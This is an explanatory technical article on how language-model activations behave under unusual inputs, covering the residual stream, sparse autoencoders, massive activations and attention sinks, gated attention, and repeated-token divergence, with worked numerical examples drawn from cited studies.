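# Keeping a language model's internal states stable under unusual inputs

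## How a language model represents text, and what a stable state is

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the passage and predicting again. To make each prediction, the network converts the passage into long lists of numbers, called activations, and does the rest of its computation on them. Activations carry information that may never appear in the output. Researchers have read from them whether a statement is true and which character a chatbot is playing.

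Most text keeps the activations within a familiar range, but some inputs push them outside it, such as one word repeated hundreds of times, badly corrupted spelling, or a long, emotionally charged conversation. Researchers study how far such inputs push the activations, whether the disturbance shrinks or grows as the computation continues, and what engineers can do about it. This matters in practice because a typing error should not make an AI medical assistant misjudge a dose, and a safety monitor that reads activations can fail when they shift for no good reason.

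### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used in Meta's Llama models, whose design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral.

A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model then looks up each token's vector (an ordered list of numbers) in a table and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and gives each token a vector of 4,096 numbers.

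Each layer contains two blocks, attention and feed-forward, and neither replaces the vector that comes in. A block computes an adjustment and adds it to what was there:

new vector = old vector + block(normalised old vector)

The running sum for a token is called its residual stream, and an activation is the state of that stream for one token at one layer. Because the blocks only add to the stream, anything an early block writes, whether useful information or a disturbance, stays there until a later block cancels it. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), however, hypothesizes that these additions give the model many short parallel paths, so that interfering with one layer need not ruin the result. This hypothesis concerns interference with layers, not unusual inputs.

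Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the block scores that token and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to mix information from those tokens. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. Because no token draws on later ones, a typing error can affect the vectors of the misspelled word and every word after it, but not the vectors of earlier words.

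The feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. It maps the vector to two longer ones, typically three or four times the original length. It then applies a nonlinear function to one of them, multiplies the two entry by entry, and maps the product back to the original length.

Before either block reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector. The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. Llama models divide each vector by its norm and multiply by the square root of the number of entries, which turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into about (0.85, 1.13). A block's output therefore depends on the vector's direction, not its length. Length still matters in the stream itself, because each block adds its adjustment to the vector as it was before rescaling. Adding (1, 0) turns (3, 4) by about 8 degrees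 but turns (30, 40) by less than 1 degree, so it is hard for later blocks to change the direction of a very long vector.

After the last layer, the model normalises each token's vector once more and multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights to get a score for every entry in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores at the last token into probabilities, which are its prediction of the next token.

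### Directions, projections and features

Much of the research rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Suresh and colleagues summarise it as the hypothesis that models encode human-recognisable concepts approximately as directions in the space of activations. A direction is a line through that space, and an activation's projection is how far along the line it lies.

For example, the projection of the activation (3, 4) onto the direction (0.8, 0.6), which has norm 1, is the sum of the products of their matching entries, 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8. Dividing the projection by the activation's norm, 5, gives a cosine similarity of 0.96. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The calculation is the same for vectors with 4,096 entries, but with more terms to add.

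A common way to find a direction is to contrast two sets of texts. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three chat models answer the same questions in their default manner and in about 275 roles, such as jester, oracle and editor. They averaged the activations over the response tokens, then subtracted the mean for the roles from the mean for the default assistant. The difference is the Assistant Axis, and projecting activations onto it roughly measures how close the model is to its usual character. Another method picks the directions in which activations vary most, but these need not correspond to anything meaningful. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, found that most of these directions overlapped little or not at all with the one that best separated moral from immoral behaviour in their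 test sentences.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for many directions at once. It is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features out of a large stock. The SAE that Suresh and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 features for the 4,096 numbers at layer 19. In symbols, for an activation x:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

Here z lists how strongly each feature is active, ReLU sets negative values to zero, x̂ is the reconstruction, and W, b and D are learned. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the balance between them. The SAE in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) enforces sparsity more directly by keeping the k strongest features and setting the rest to zero.

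Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, but features can themselves be unstable, so studies of stability need to use them with care. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports paraphrase attacks on several networks that rewrite activations as features. In the worst layer, the overlap between the top 20 features before and after paraphrasing fell by 73 percent for minor paraphrases and by 95 percent for major ones. The change may come partly from the language model and partly from the network that describes its activations, and the overlap alone cannot separate the two.

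### Unusual inputs and extreme states

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the text the model was trained on. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* distinguishes two causes: covariate shift, in which the inputs look different, and semantic shift, in which the relation between an input and its correct label differs. A misspelled question whose answer is unchanged is an example of covariate shift.

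Researchers can't easily tell which inputs are unfamiliar to a large model, because its training text is vast and usually secret. Suresh and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on synthetic children's stories that contain practically no typing errors. They used single characters as tokens, so any misspelling would be new to the model. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used perplexity as a stand-in for unfamiliarity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of one tenth, the perplexity is 10. For OLMo, a model whose training text is public, they found that a statement's perplexity tracked how often its word sequences occurred in that text.

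"Out of distribution" describes an input, while an extreme state is a property of the activation. There are three kinds of extreme state, which we can distinguish using the two-number example. Suppose that ordinary text produces activations with a norm between 4 and 6 and a projection onto (0.8, 0.6) between 3 and 5, all on the same side of that direction as (3, 4).

| Activation | Norm | Projection | What is unusual |
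|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 4.8 | nothing |
| (30, 40) | 50 | 48 | size |
| (4.68, 1.76) | 5 | 4.8 | position |
| (−3, 4) | 5 | 0 | value along the direction |

Extreme size is the easiest to detect because it can be measured by the vector's norm, and the projection grows with it. But many models also produce such vectors on ordinary prompts, with a few values, called massive activations, that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A large norm therefore doesn't prove that something has gone wrong.

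The activation (4.68, 1.76) has a normal norm and projection, but it lies on the other side of the line from everything that ordinary text produces. Suresh and colleagues call such states "off-manifold", where the manifold is the region that familiar text fills. A tool that measures only an activation's norm, or only its projection onto one direction, will miss these states. An SAE may detect them, because it either uses more features than usual to describe the activation or reconstructs it badly.

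An extreme value along a meaningful direction has the clearest link to behaviour. If the direction (0.8, 0.6) stood for the usual assistant character, then the state (−3, 4) would mean the model had lost that character, even though the norm had not changed. The normal range has to be measured, because it is not necessarily near the middle of the scale. Lu and colleagues placed the default assistant on the main line of variation among characters, which runs close to the Assistant Axis, and found it 0.03 from one end on a scale from 0 to 1. A value in the middle of that scale would therefore be a sign of trouble.

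### What stability means

No paper appears to define "interpretive robustness", though it would be a natural name for this subject, and similar established terms mean other things. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* requires explanations of a model's decisions to be similar for similar inputs. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (2022) measures "interpretation consistency", which compares how much each word contributed to a prediction before and after an attack on the text. The closest term is "representational stability", from *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* by Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025). They fit a classifier to a model's activations to separate true statements from the rest, then change the definition of truth and measure how far the boundary moves. They vary the labels, whereas stability under unusual inputs concerns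 changes to the text.

A workable definition of a stable state has three conditions. Changes to a text that preserve its meaning should have little effect on the activations, but changes to its meaning should still affect them. A disturbance should also not grow without limit through the layers or over the turns of a conversation.

A model might read "The dose is 5 mg", "Teh dose is 5 mg" or "The dose is 5 g", followed by the question "Is that a normal amount?" The misspelling swaps two letters and leaves the meaning unchanged, but deleting the letter m makes the dose a thousand times larger. We therefore can't tell how much the activations should change from the size of an edit, or from how strange the edited text looks, since "The dose is 5 g" is correct English.

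Measured stability depends on which tokens' vectors are compared. The misspelling is at the start, so it can affect every later token. It may also split one token into two, which shifts the position of every token after it. In the sentence about grams, every vector up to and including the one for "5" is identical to the original at every layer. An average over all the tokens would therefore tend to make the model look more stable under the change of unit and less stable under the typo. Comparing vectors at the last token of the question is fairer, because that token is the same in all three texts and the model computes the beginning of its answer there.

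If the typo has moved the activation by a distance of 1 at this point and the change of unit has moved it by 8, the model passes. If the distances are 6 and 2, the spelling affects the activation more than the dose does, and the model is unstable even if it answers all three questions correctly.

The displacement should also stay under control as it passes through the layers. A typo makes a large difference at the input to the first block, where the vectors come straight from the lookup table. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* proposes that early layers use the surrounding words to turn raw tokens into higher-level representations. If so, the representation of "Teh" may become that of an ordinary "The" within a few layers. Small rates of growth or shrinkage compound over many layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 64 blocks, and a disturbance that grew by 10 percent in each would end more than 400 times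 as large, while one that shrank by 10 percent in each would nearly vanish. The number of blocks limits the growth within a single pass but not over a conversation, because the model's output becomes part of its later input.

A stable state should still register a typo, since a proofreading assistant would otherwise be useless, so "little" cannot mean "not at all". *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much of a state's movement may simply register the alteration. The study posed 4,411 factual and mathematical questions to 16 models in many forms (reworded, reformatted, placed in a different context or translated). Between 93 and 96 percent of the squared displacement was common to all questions altered in the same way. Translation, for example, shifts every question in much the same way, which looks more like a record of the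 language than a loss of the fact. A fair test removes that common shift and compares what remains with the usual distance between two different facts of the same type.

By that measure, the models do react more to meaning than to wording, though the gap is modest. Shi and colleagues scored stability from 0 to 1 and compared rewordings with edits that substituted a different fact of similar length. In the three models they tested this way, changing the fact altered the score by about 0.44 to 0.47, while changes that kept the fact altered it by 0.12 to 0.27. At the upper end, changing only the form had more than half the effect of changing the fact.

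The definition of a stable state must also require activations to change when the meaning of the text changes. Without this requirement, a model whose activations never changed would count as perfectly stable under typos, even though it would give the same answer for 5 milligrams and 5 grams. Nearly constant states do occur inside working models, but their stability should not count as robustness. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations leave the vectors of a few tokens almost the same whatever the text, so these vectors act as built-in settings of the model and contain almost no information about the input.

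### Why the same output proves little

Checking only whether the answer changes can miss changes in the activations, because the last step of the computation reduces thousands of numbers to a choice of one token. Suppose a vocabulary has two words, whose scores are the two entries of the final activation. The activation (3, 1) selects the first word with a probability of 88 percent, and (3, 2.9) selects the same word with 52 percent. The output is the same, but in the second case another small disturbance may change it.

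In models that answer questions about images, the activations can move even when the answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) altered pictures and recorded the answers and activations of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model of this type. Writing misleading text across the picture changed 19 percent of the answers. At the last token before a multiple-choice answer, the cosine similarity to the original activation averaged 0.918, compared with 0.995 when they only shifted the picture sideways. These averages include both changed and unchanged answers, so they don't show how far the activations moved when the answer stayed the same. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) compares the two groups directly. In every layer, alterations that changed the answer moved the activations at least as far, on average, as those that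 did not. The size of the movement is therefore some indication of whether the answer changed.

Haller and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. The two became harder to separate as typos, odd word order or translation made the statements less familiar. The same decline appeared when they kept only the questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly on a standard test. They also tested negation, which reverses a statement's truth and so doesn't preserve its meaning, but that objection doesn't apply to the typos and translations. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Perturbations Propagate* that even two measures of output can disagree. In GPT-2, an old and small model, replacing 30 percent of the tokens at random changed the generated text about as much as replacing 30 percent of the words. But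 the average negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the text is under the model, rose from 3.9 to 8.6 with random tokens and only to 7.4 with random words.

Even among questions a model answers correctly, those with less stable activations are more likely to be answered wrongly when altered. Shi and colleagues took the questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered correctly in their original wording and split them into two groups by how stable the activations were. On a kind of alteration that had not been used to score stability, the model was right 84 percent of the time for the more stable questions and 66 percent for the less stable ones. This correlation may arise because easier questions are both more stable and more often answered correctly, but an intervention provides somewhat stronger evidence for the link. When the researchers replaced the late-layer activation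 of an altered question with the one from its original wording, the model answered correctly in 87 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent when the replacement came from a different question of the same type.

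## Very large activation values and what they do

Many models produce massive activations on ordinary prompts. These occur in a few channels (positions in the vector) of a few tokens, nearly always including the first. We need to know how a model produces them and what depends on them to tell them apart from the effects of a strange input.

### How the values appear and disappear

Sun and colleagues tracked the three largest entries through the blocks of several Llama and Qwen models. These entries start at an ordinary size, jump at one or two early blocks, stay level through the middle of the model and fall back near the end. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, they jump at block 4 and fall at block 62. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, they jump at block 14 and fall at blocks 70 and 72.

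The plateau is long because the residual stream carries the large values forward, and the blocks that follow typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel the large values by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The vector from which the model predicts the next token is then of ordinary size, so the last layer's output alone doesn't show that the large values were there.

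### The feed-forward block as an amplifier

The sudden jump comes from a feed-forward block, which multiplies together two vectors computed from the same input. Both factors grow with the input, so their product can grow with its square. In Llama 2 7B, the block's nonlinear function leaves its input nearly unchanged for the tokens that develop massive activations. Each output channel k is then approximately a weighted sum of products of pairs of input entries:

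output_k ≈ hᵀ S_k h

Here h is the normalised input vector and S_k is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the block's weights. Such a matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, each with its own factor, called an eigenvalue. For most channels no eigenvalue stands out. For the channels that carry massive activations, Sun and colleagues found one eigenvalue, λ, far larger than the rest, so that only its direction s matters:

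output_k ≈ λ (s · h)²

The direction s has norm 1, so s · h is the projection of the input onto it. Normalisation gives h a norm of √d, where d is the number of entries, and a projection is the norm times the cosine of the angle θ between the two vectors. The size of the output follows:

s · h = √d cos θ

output_k ≈ λ d cos² θ

The paper prints the last line differently, as λ√d cos θ, which can't be right because the line before it squares the projection, and squaring √d cos θ gives d cos² θ. The printed version would also make the output proportional to the cosine, although Sun and colleagues call the block a "directional quadratic amplifier". The surrounding argument uses the squared form, so the squares seem to have been left out by mistake.

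The difference is large. In a model with d = 4,096, √d is 64, and the two formulas give these values:

| Cosine | Projection | Output, λd cos² θ | Output, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 10.24λ | 3.2λ |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1,024λ | 32λ |

The output grows with the square of the cosine between h and s, so a tenfold increase in the cosine makes the output a hundred times larger. The squared length of h is 4,096, spread over 4,096 perpendicular directions, so if h has no particular relation to s, its squared projection onto s is about 1 and the output is about λ. If h points exactly along s, the output is 4,096λ. The same weights can therefore have little effect on nearly every token and produce enormous values for a few. The output also rises more steeply as the alignment improves, so a worst-case bound on how much the block can magnify a disturbance has to allow for the steepest part.

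The affected channels share nearly the same direction s, which explains why they always rise together and why the ratios between them hardly vary. If λ is 2 for one channel and 1 for another, the first output is twice the second, however closely the input aligns with s.

A squared response makes the growth sudden, but models can produce large values without it. Sun and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models from scratch, each with about 7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of text, and changed one feature at a time. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard version, 688 when they replaced the feed-forward block with a single linear layer, and 637 when they replaced it with more attention. These last two models built up their large values gradually over many layers.

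### Why the first token is affected

Whether a token develops massive activations depends mostly on its position. Sun and colleagues tested seven models by placing each token in the vocabulary at the start of the input, and between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of tokens developed massive activations. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions. The exceptions at the start were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embedding vectors had stayed close to their initial values.

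The first token has nothing before it, so it attends only to itself, and the attention block applies the same linear map to the first token of every prompt. In trained models, this map turns the vector towards s. The vectors for full stops and newlines also turn towards s, but for a different reason. They come out of the early normalisation steps unusually large, which leads several attention heads to put most of their weight on the token itself, whatever the preceding text. The token is then almost as isolated as a first token. A long run of one repeated word can come close to the same condition, because a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector.

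### From a huge value to an attention sink

When a token's vector has a few very large entries, the next normalisation step shrinks the rest to almost nothing, which removes most of the vector's content. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, of which one is 2,000, another is 1,000 and the rest are about 1 in size. Its norm is about 2,237. Dividing by the norm and multiplying by 64 turns the two large entries into 57.2 and 28.6, and the others into about 0.03. Suppose a second token has entries of 1,000 and 500 in the same two channels, and unrelated entries of about 1 in size elsewhere. After normalisation, its large entries are 57.1 and 28.6, and its small ones are about 0.06. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is about 0.998, even though 4,094 of their 4,096 entries are unrelated.

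Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the vectors of different affected tokens vary before the early block that creates the massive activations. After that block, the vectors point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities approaching 1.

This near-constant vector produces attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Each attention head maps every normalised vector to two shorter ones, a query and a key. The attention score from one token to another depends on how well the first token's query matches the second token's key. A nearly constant vector has a nearly constant key, so training can produce queries that match it well on any prompt. Attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, so a small advantage in score becomes a large share of attention. If the sink's score exceeds those of 100 other tokens by 5,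 the sink receives about 60 percent of the attention. Sun and colleagues found that in some heads, ordinary queries lie closer to the sink's key than to the keys of other tokens. In heads without a sink, ordinary queries are about equally close to both kinds of key.

Attention sinks are common. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025) reports that in a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7 percent of all attention on average, and 83 percent in one layer.

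A plausible reason is that a head's attention weights must add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant. Weight on the sink adds roughly the same fixed vector whatever the text, so it brings in nothing misleading. Sun and colleagues also noticed that heads with sinks otherwise attend mainly to nearby tokens, which suggests that the sink keeps distant text from interfering. They tested this by training a model only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096, so that short contexts no longer counted. They counted a head as having a sink if, on average, it gave more than 30 percent of its attention to some token in the first half of a 64-token text. The share of such heads fell from 46 to 13 percent, with no change in perplexity. The largest activation, however, rose from 3,818 to 38,470, which shows that sinks can become rarer while massive activations grow, although the two usually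 occur together.

### Changing a single channel

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Mao, Chen and colleagues narrow the cause down further. They fed random five-token sequences to LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model with 2,048 channels. Massive activations of about 400 arise in the feed-forward block of its second layer. In one example, channel 894 of the first token had a value of 8.8 at the input to this block, while every other channel was below 2 in absolute value. In the other four tokens, channel 894 had values between −0.8 and 1.0.

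To check that this channel mattered, the researchers gave the block random inputs and swapped the largest value into a chosen channel. The output contained massive activations when that value was in channel 894, but not when it was in channel 0 or 1742. They found a corresponding channel in five other models with up to 32 billion parameters, always in an early layer. In the Qwen and Ministral models, the value has to be strongly negative instead of strongly positive.

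Mao and colleagues also derive quadratic growth, but they correct part of the explanation by Sun and colleagues, who assume that the nonlinear function leaves its input nearly unchanged. This holds approximately for Llama 2 7B, where the cosine similarity between the function's input and output is 0.97, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B the similarity is only 0.23. Mao and colleagues rely only on the fact that the function leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. When one channel has a very large value x, each term inside the block therefore either grows as x² or becomes negligible, and the total is approximately x² times a fixed vector. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, that vector comes almost entirely from one of the 8,192 columns of the block's last weight matrix, and the column is itself concentrated in a few channels.

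Mao and colleagues then ran the model on ten natural sentences, overwriting channel 894 of the first token before the second layer's feed-forward block, and measured attention in the third layer. At the channel's normal value of 8.81, the first token received 0.89 of the attention, averaged over all the tokens in a sentence. This sink score stayed near 0.89 as they lowered the channel to −2.5. At −7.5 and below, it was about 0.46, and the massive activations had disappeared.

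This one number has a large causal effect, but it probably does not control the sink alone. The other tokens had values near zero in channel 894, and giving the first token such a value did not weaken the sink. Only a strongly negative value did, probably because other channels of the first token also strengthen the sink and the researchers had to overcome their effect too. The remaining score of 0.46 is hard to interpret because the first few tokens of a sentence have little else to attend to. In a ten-token sentence, spreading attention evenly would give the first token an average of 0.29.

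In May, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*) had traced the effect to one layer. In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7, where the first token's activation grows to several hundred times its previous size. They give normalisation a larger role. After rescaling a vector, a normalisation step multiplies each channel by a learned factor, and in this layer the first token's values are concentrated in the channels with the largest factors. Its vector therefore leaves the step much longer than those of other tokens, and the feed-forward block then does most of the amplifying. This fits the account by Sun and colleagues, who absorb the learned factors into the weights of the following block. "Single" is a little too strong, though, since Sun and colleagues found that two early blocks contribute in Qwen2.5 7B.

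### Extreme values in normal operation

Shi, Wang and colleagues tested how much a trained model depends on these values. From layer 7 onwards, they set some channels of the first token to zero just before each attention block, starting with those that had the largest learned factors. Their version of Qwen3-4B averaged 64.4 percent on five benchmarks without masking, 64.9 with a tenth of the channels masked, and 64.6 with seven tenths masked. With all of them masked, the average fell to 37.9. The score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 53.8 to 27.7, which is close to guessing.

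Masking every channel also deletes the first token's meaning, so losing the sink isn't the only cause of the collapse. In a more specific comparison from the same study, masking the channels with the largest activations substantially worsened performance, while masking by learned factors improved it slightly. But the model could largely adapt when the researchers fine-tuned it with all the first token's channels masked, averaging 62.2.

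Earlier work on long texts suggests the same. Some systems save memory by discarding the stored keys of old tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) recounts that discarding the first few tokens raised perplexity by orders of magnitude, and that keeping four of them brought it back down. These tokens carried almost no meaning, but attention throughout the model relied on their presence.

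Sinks tend to accompany good training. When Sun and colleagues doubled the training text to 200 billion tokens, perplexity improved from 10.1 to 9.5 and the share of heads with a sink rose from 46 to 63 percent. Badly chosen learning rates tended to reduce that share. The size of the massive activations did not follow this pattern. It halved with the longer training, and it more than tripled, to 12,275, when they switched off weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Once an activation dominates its vector, making it larger has little effect on the vector after normalisation.

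Extreme values can therefore be part of normal operation, so a test for disturbed states needs a baseline that accounts for them. A first token should be compared with the first tokens of ordinary prompts. A value of 2,000 is normal at that position but suspicious in the middle of a sentence, and a first token without its usual massive activation may be a sign of trouble. Comparing vectors from different prompts also requires care, because a few channels with huge values can dominate the distance between them.

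### Changing the normalisation

There are still good reasons to build models without massive activations. Engineers often store activations in few bits to make a model cheaper to run. Eight bits give 256 levels. If these cover the range from −2,000 to 2,000, they are about 16 apart, so an entry of 1 rounds to zero. Rounding also harms training. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 1,024 and 2,048 are 8 apart, so adding 1 to a value in this range has no effect.

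One remedy is to normalise each block's output as well as its input. This "sandwich" normalisation limits how much a single block can add to the residual stream. A more radical option is to replace the usual normalisation with a function such as tanh, which squashes each entry separately into a bounded range. For example, tanh(0.5x) turns 2,000 into 1 and 1 into 0.46. This keeps the large entry from shrinking the small ones, which happens when the whole vector is divided by its norm.

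Sun and colleagues trained both kinds of model, along with models that have gates, which the next part explains. All the models in this table have the same basic design and the same amount of training text:

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| sandwich, input normalisation on queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
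| separate squashing of each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| input-dependent gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| input-dependent gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| one input-dependent gate per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| fixed gate for each channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |

Changing the normalisation shrinks the massive activations by a factor of 7 to 40 but does not remove the sinks. Separate squashing even increases the number of sinks, so a model evidently has other ways to mark the first token as a default target for attention. None of these changes made perplexity worse, but differences of 0.1 or 0.2 are too small to rank the designs.

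### Gating the attention output

A gate acts on the attention block instead. After a head has mixed information from the earlier tokens, the gate multiplies each entry of the result by a number between 0 and 1:

gated output = output × σ(hW)

Here h is the normalised vector of the current token, W is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The multiplication is entry by entry. If the earlier text contains nothing relevant to the current token, the gate can bring the head's output close to zero, so the head no longer has to direct its attention to a harmless token.

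Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants of such gates. In their 15-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens, giving every channel of every head its own gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. The largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76, and the MMLU score rose from 58.8 to 60.8.

When the researchers gated the vectors that go into the mix instead of the result, the largest activation fell to 125, but the first token still received 29.7 percent of the attention. When all heads shared one set of gates, the first token received 30.1 percent. Gates that could not fall below 0.5 had almost no effect, leaving the largest activation at 892 and the first token's share at 45.1 percent. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern, and in their models a fixed gate that ignored the input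 left nearly all the sinks. A gate can replace a sink only if it responds to the current token, differs between heads and can close almost completely.

Gating adds few parameters and little running time. Gates for every channel added 201 million parameters to the 15 billion, while one gate per head added only 1.6 million and still reduced the first token's share of attention to 7.3 percent and the largest activation to 98. Qiu and colleagues report that running time increased by less than 2 percent. Using 201 million parameters for additional attention heads instead lowered perplexity only to 5.95, so the gates' better perplexity doesn't come simply from having more parameters. The main practical limitation is that the gate has to be present during training, so these results don't offer a quick fix for an existing model.

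Researchers are still working out why gating works. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, asked whether a gate turns down the whole output or acts specifically on the sink. A sink makes the outputs of many tokens vary together, in a pattern that follows how strongly each token attends to it. In a gated Qwen model with about 1 billion parameters, the patterns most closely aligned with the sink kept 74 percent of their strength after the gate, measured on a standardised scale, while weakly aligned patterns kept 94.5 percent. When Kim and colleagues replaced the separate gates with their average across channels, the gap nearly disappeared. But this selectivity can't be the whole explanation, because models trained with one gate per head also lose most of their sinks.

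The effect may depend on scale. Rizwan and colleagues trained four models with about one million parameters each and could not reproduce the published reduction in sinks from gating, but models this small are weak evidence about ones thousands of times larger. Qwen3-Next already uses gating, as do the layers of Kimi K3 that attend to the whole text. Kimi K3 accepts inputs of a million tokens, but Rizwan and colleagues point out that its technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. Qiu and colleagues tested inputs of at most 128,000 tokens.

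Qiu and colleagues also report better "stability", by which they mean smoother training. In one comparison at a high learning rate, training succeeded only with the gate. This is different from activations holding steady when someone misspells a prompt. Their tests on long inputs are more relevant to unusual inputs. Within the 32,000 tokens the models were trained to handle, the gate made almost no difference, with scores of 79.8 and 79.5 on a test of long-text abilities at the full length. They then extended both models to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how the models encode position, without further training. At that length the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Even at 32,000 tokens, the adjustment lowered the ordinary model's score by 41.6 points and the gated model's by 6.9. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model relies on its sinks to balance attention, and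 that the sinks stop working properly when the position encoding changes, but they have not tested this directly.

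## Repeated and rarely trained tokens

The circuit that gives the first token its massive activation can also switch on in the middle of a text. The best-known trigger is a long run of one word. A model told to repeat "poem" many times may comply for a while and then switch to unrelated text. In one example, Llama 1 began writing about the United States in the nineteenth century. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure, called repeated-token divergence, to the attention sink.

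### How the model recognises the first token

Llama models have no direct signal for a token's absolute position. Their position encoding changes only the queries and keys, and so affects how much attention one token gives another. But the first attention block of Llama 2 makes use of the fact that the first token can attend only to itself. Yona and colleagues found that queries and keys in this block are nearly at right angles, which makes each token favour tokens other than itself. The first token can't do this, so the block's output for it looks different from the output for any later token. A single neuron in the next feed-forward block separates the two groups perfectly. (A neuron is one entry of the long vector inside that block, together with its input and output weights.)

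In the following layer, one or two "sink neurons" respond to this difference and add very large values to the first token's residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, these neurons are in the second layer, where Sun and colleagues found the jump in massive activations.

### Why a run of one word looks the same

In effect, the first attention block detects a text that consists of one token, and a long run of identical tokens resembles such a text. Suppose a prompt has k tokens of instructions followed by n copies of a word, and the attention score of each instruction token exceeds that of each copy by a. For the last copy:

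share of attention on the instructions = k·eᵃ / (k·eᵃ + n)

With five instruction tokens and a margin of 3, the instruction's share of attention is 67 percent after 50 copies, 9 percent after 1,000 and 2 percent after 4,000. The rest goes to the copies, whose vectors are still identical at this point, so the result is nearly the same as for the word alone. Yona and colleagues prove more generally that as the number of copies grows, the model's representation of the last copy approaches its representation of the word without context.

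They also checked this in Llama 2 by repeating the words "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla". As the number of copies rose to 500, the output of the first attention block moved towards its output for the single word. In the layer with the sink neurons, the norm of the repeated word's vector also rose, approaching that of the start token, a marker that usually opens a text. In later layers, the copies drew about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence.

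The number of copies needed to produce a sink varied widely:

| Model | Copies needed | Layer of the sink neurons, counting from 0 | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 1 | 2 |

The effect also depends on which word is repeated. In Llama 2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" produced no sink. The four models share the sink neurons, but Yona and colleagues found the first attention block behaving as described above only in Llama 2.

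Yona and colleagues tested whether the sink neurons cause the high norms by setting the neurons' values to zero. The norms fell sharply at the start token and the repeated words in all four models. It is less certain that the high norms lead the model to produce unrelated text. A vector with massive activations loses most of its content at the next normalisation, so the model probably predicts the next word as if a new document were beginning. The researchers support this link with sample outputs in which suppressing the sink kept the model on task, but they don't report how often that works.

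### Other triggers and a patch

The same effect can occur without exact repetition. In Llama 2, different heads of the first attention block handle different groups of tokens. When a text contains only tokens from one group, the head responsible has no tokens from other groups to attend to, and the block treats the tokens like first tokens. Even two different word fragments from the same group had much higher norms than ordinary tokens. A filter that looks for repeated words would miss such texts, though Yona and colleagues did not measure how often these texts disrupt a model.

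Their patch acts on the sink neuron instead. While the model reads a prompt, the patch copies the neuron's value at the second token, where it is normally low, to every later token. It then holds the neuron at that value while the model generates text, and leaves the first token's sink in place.

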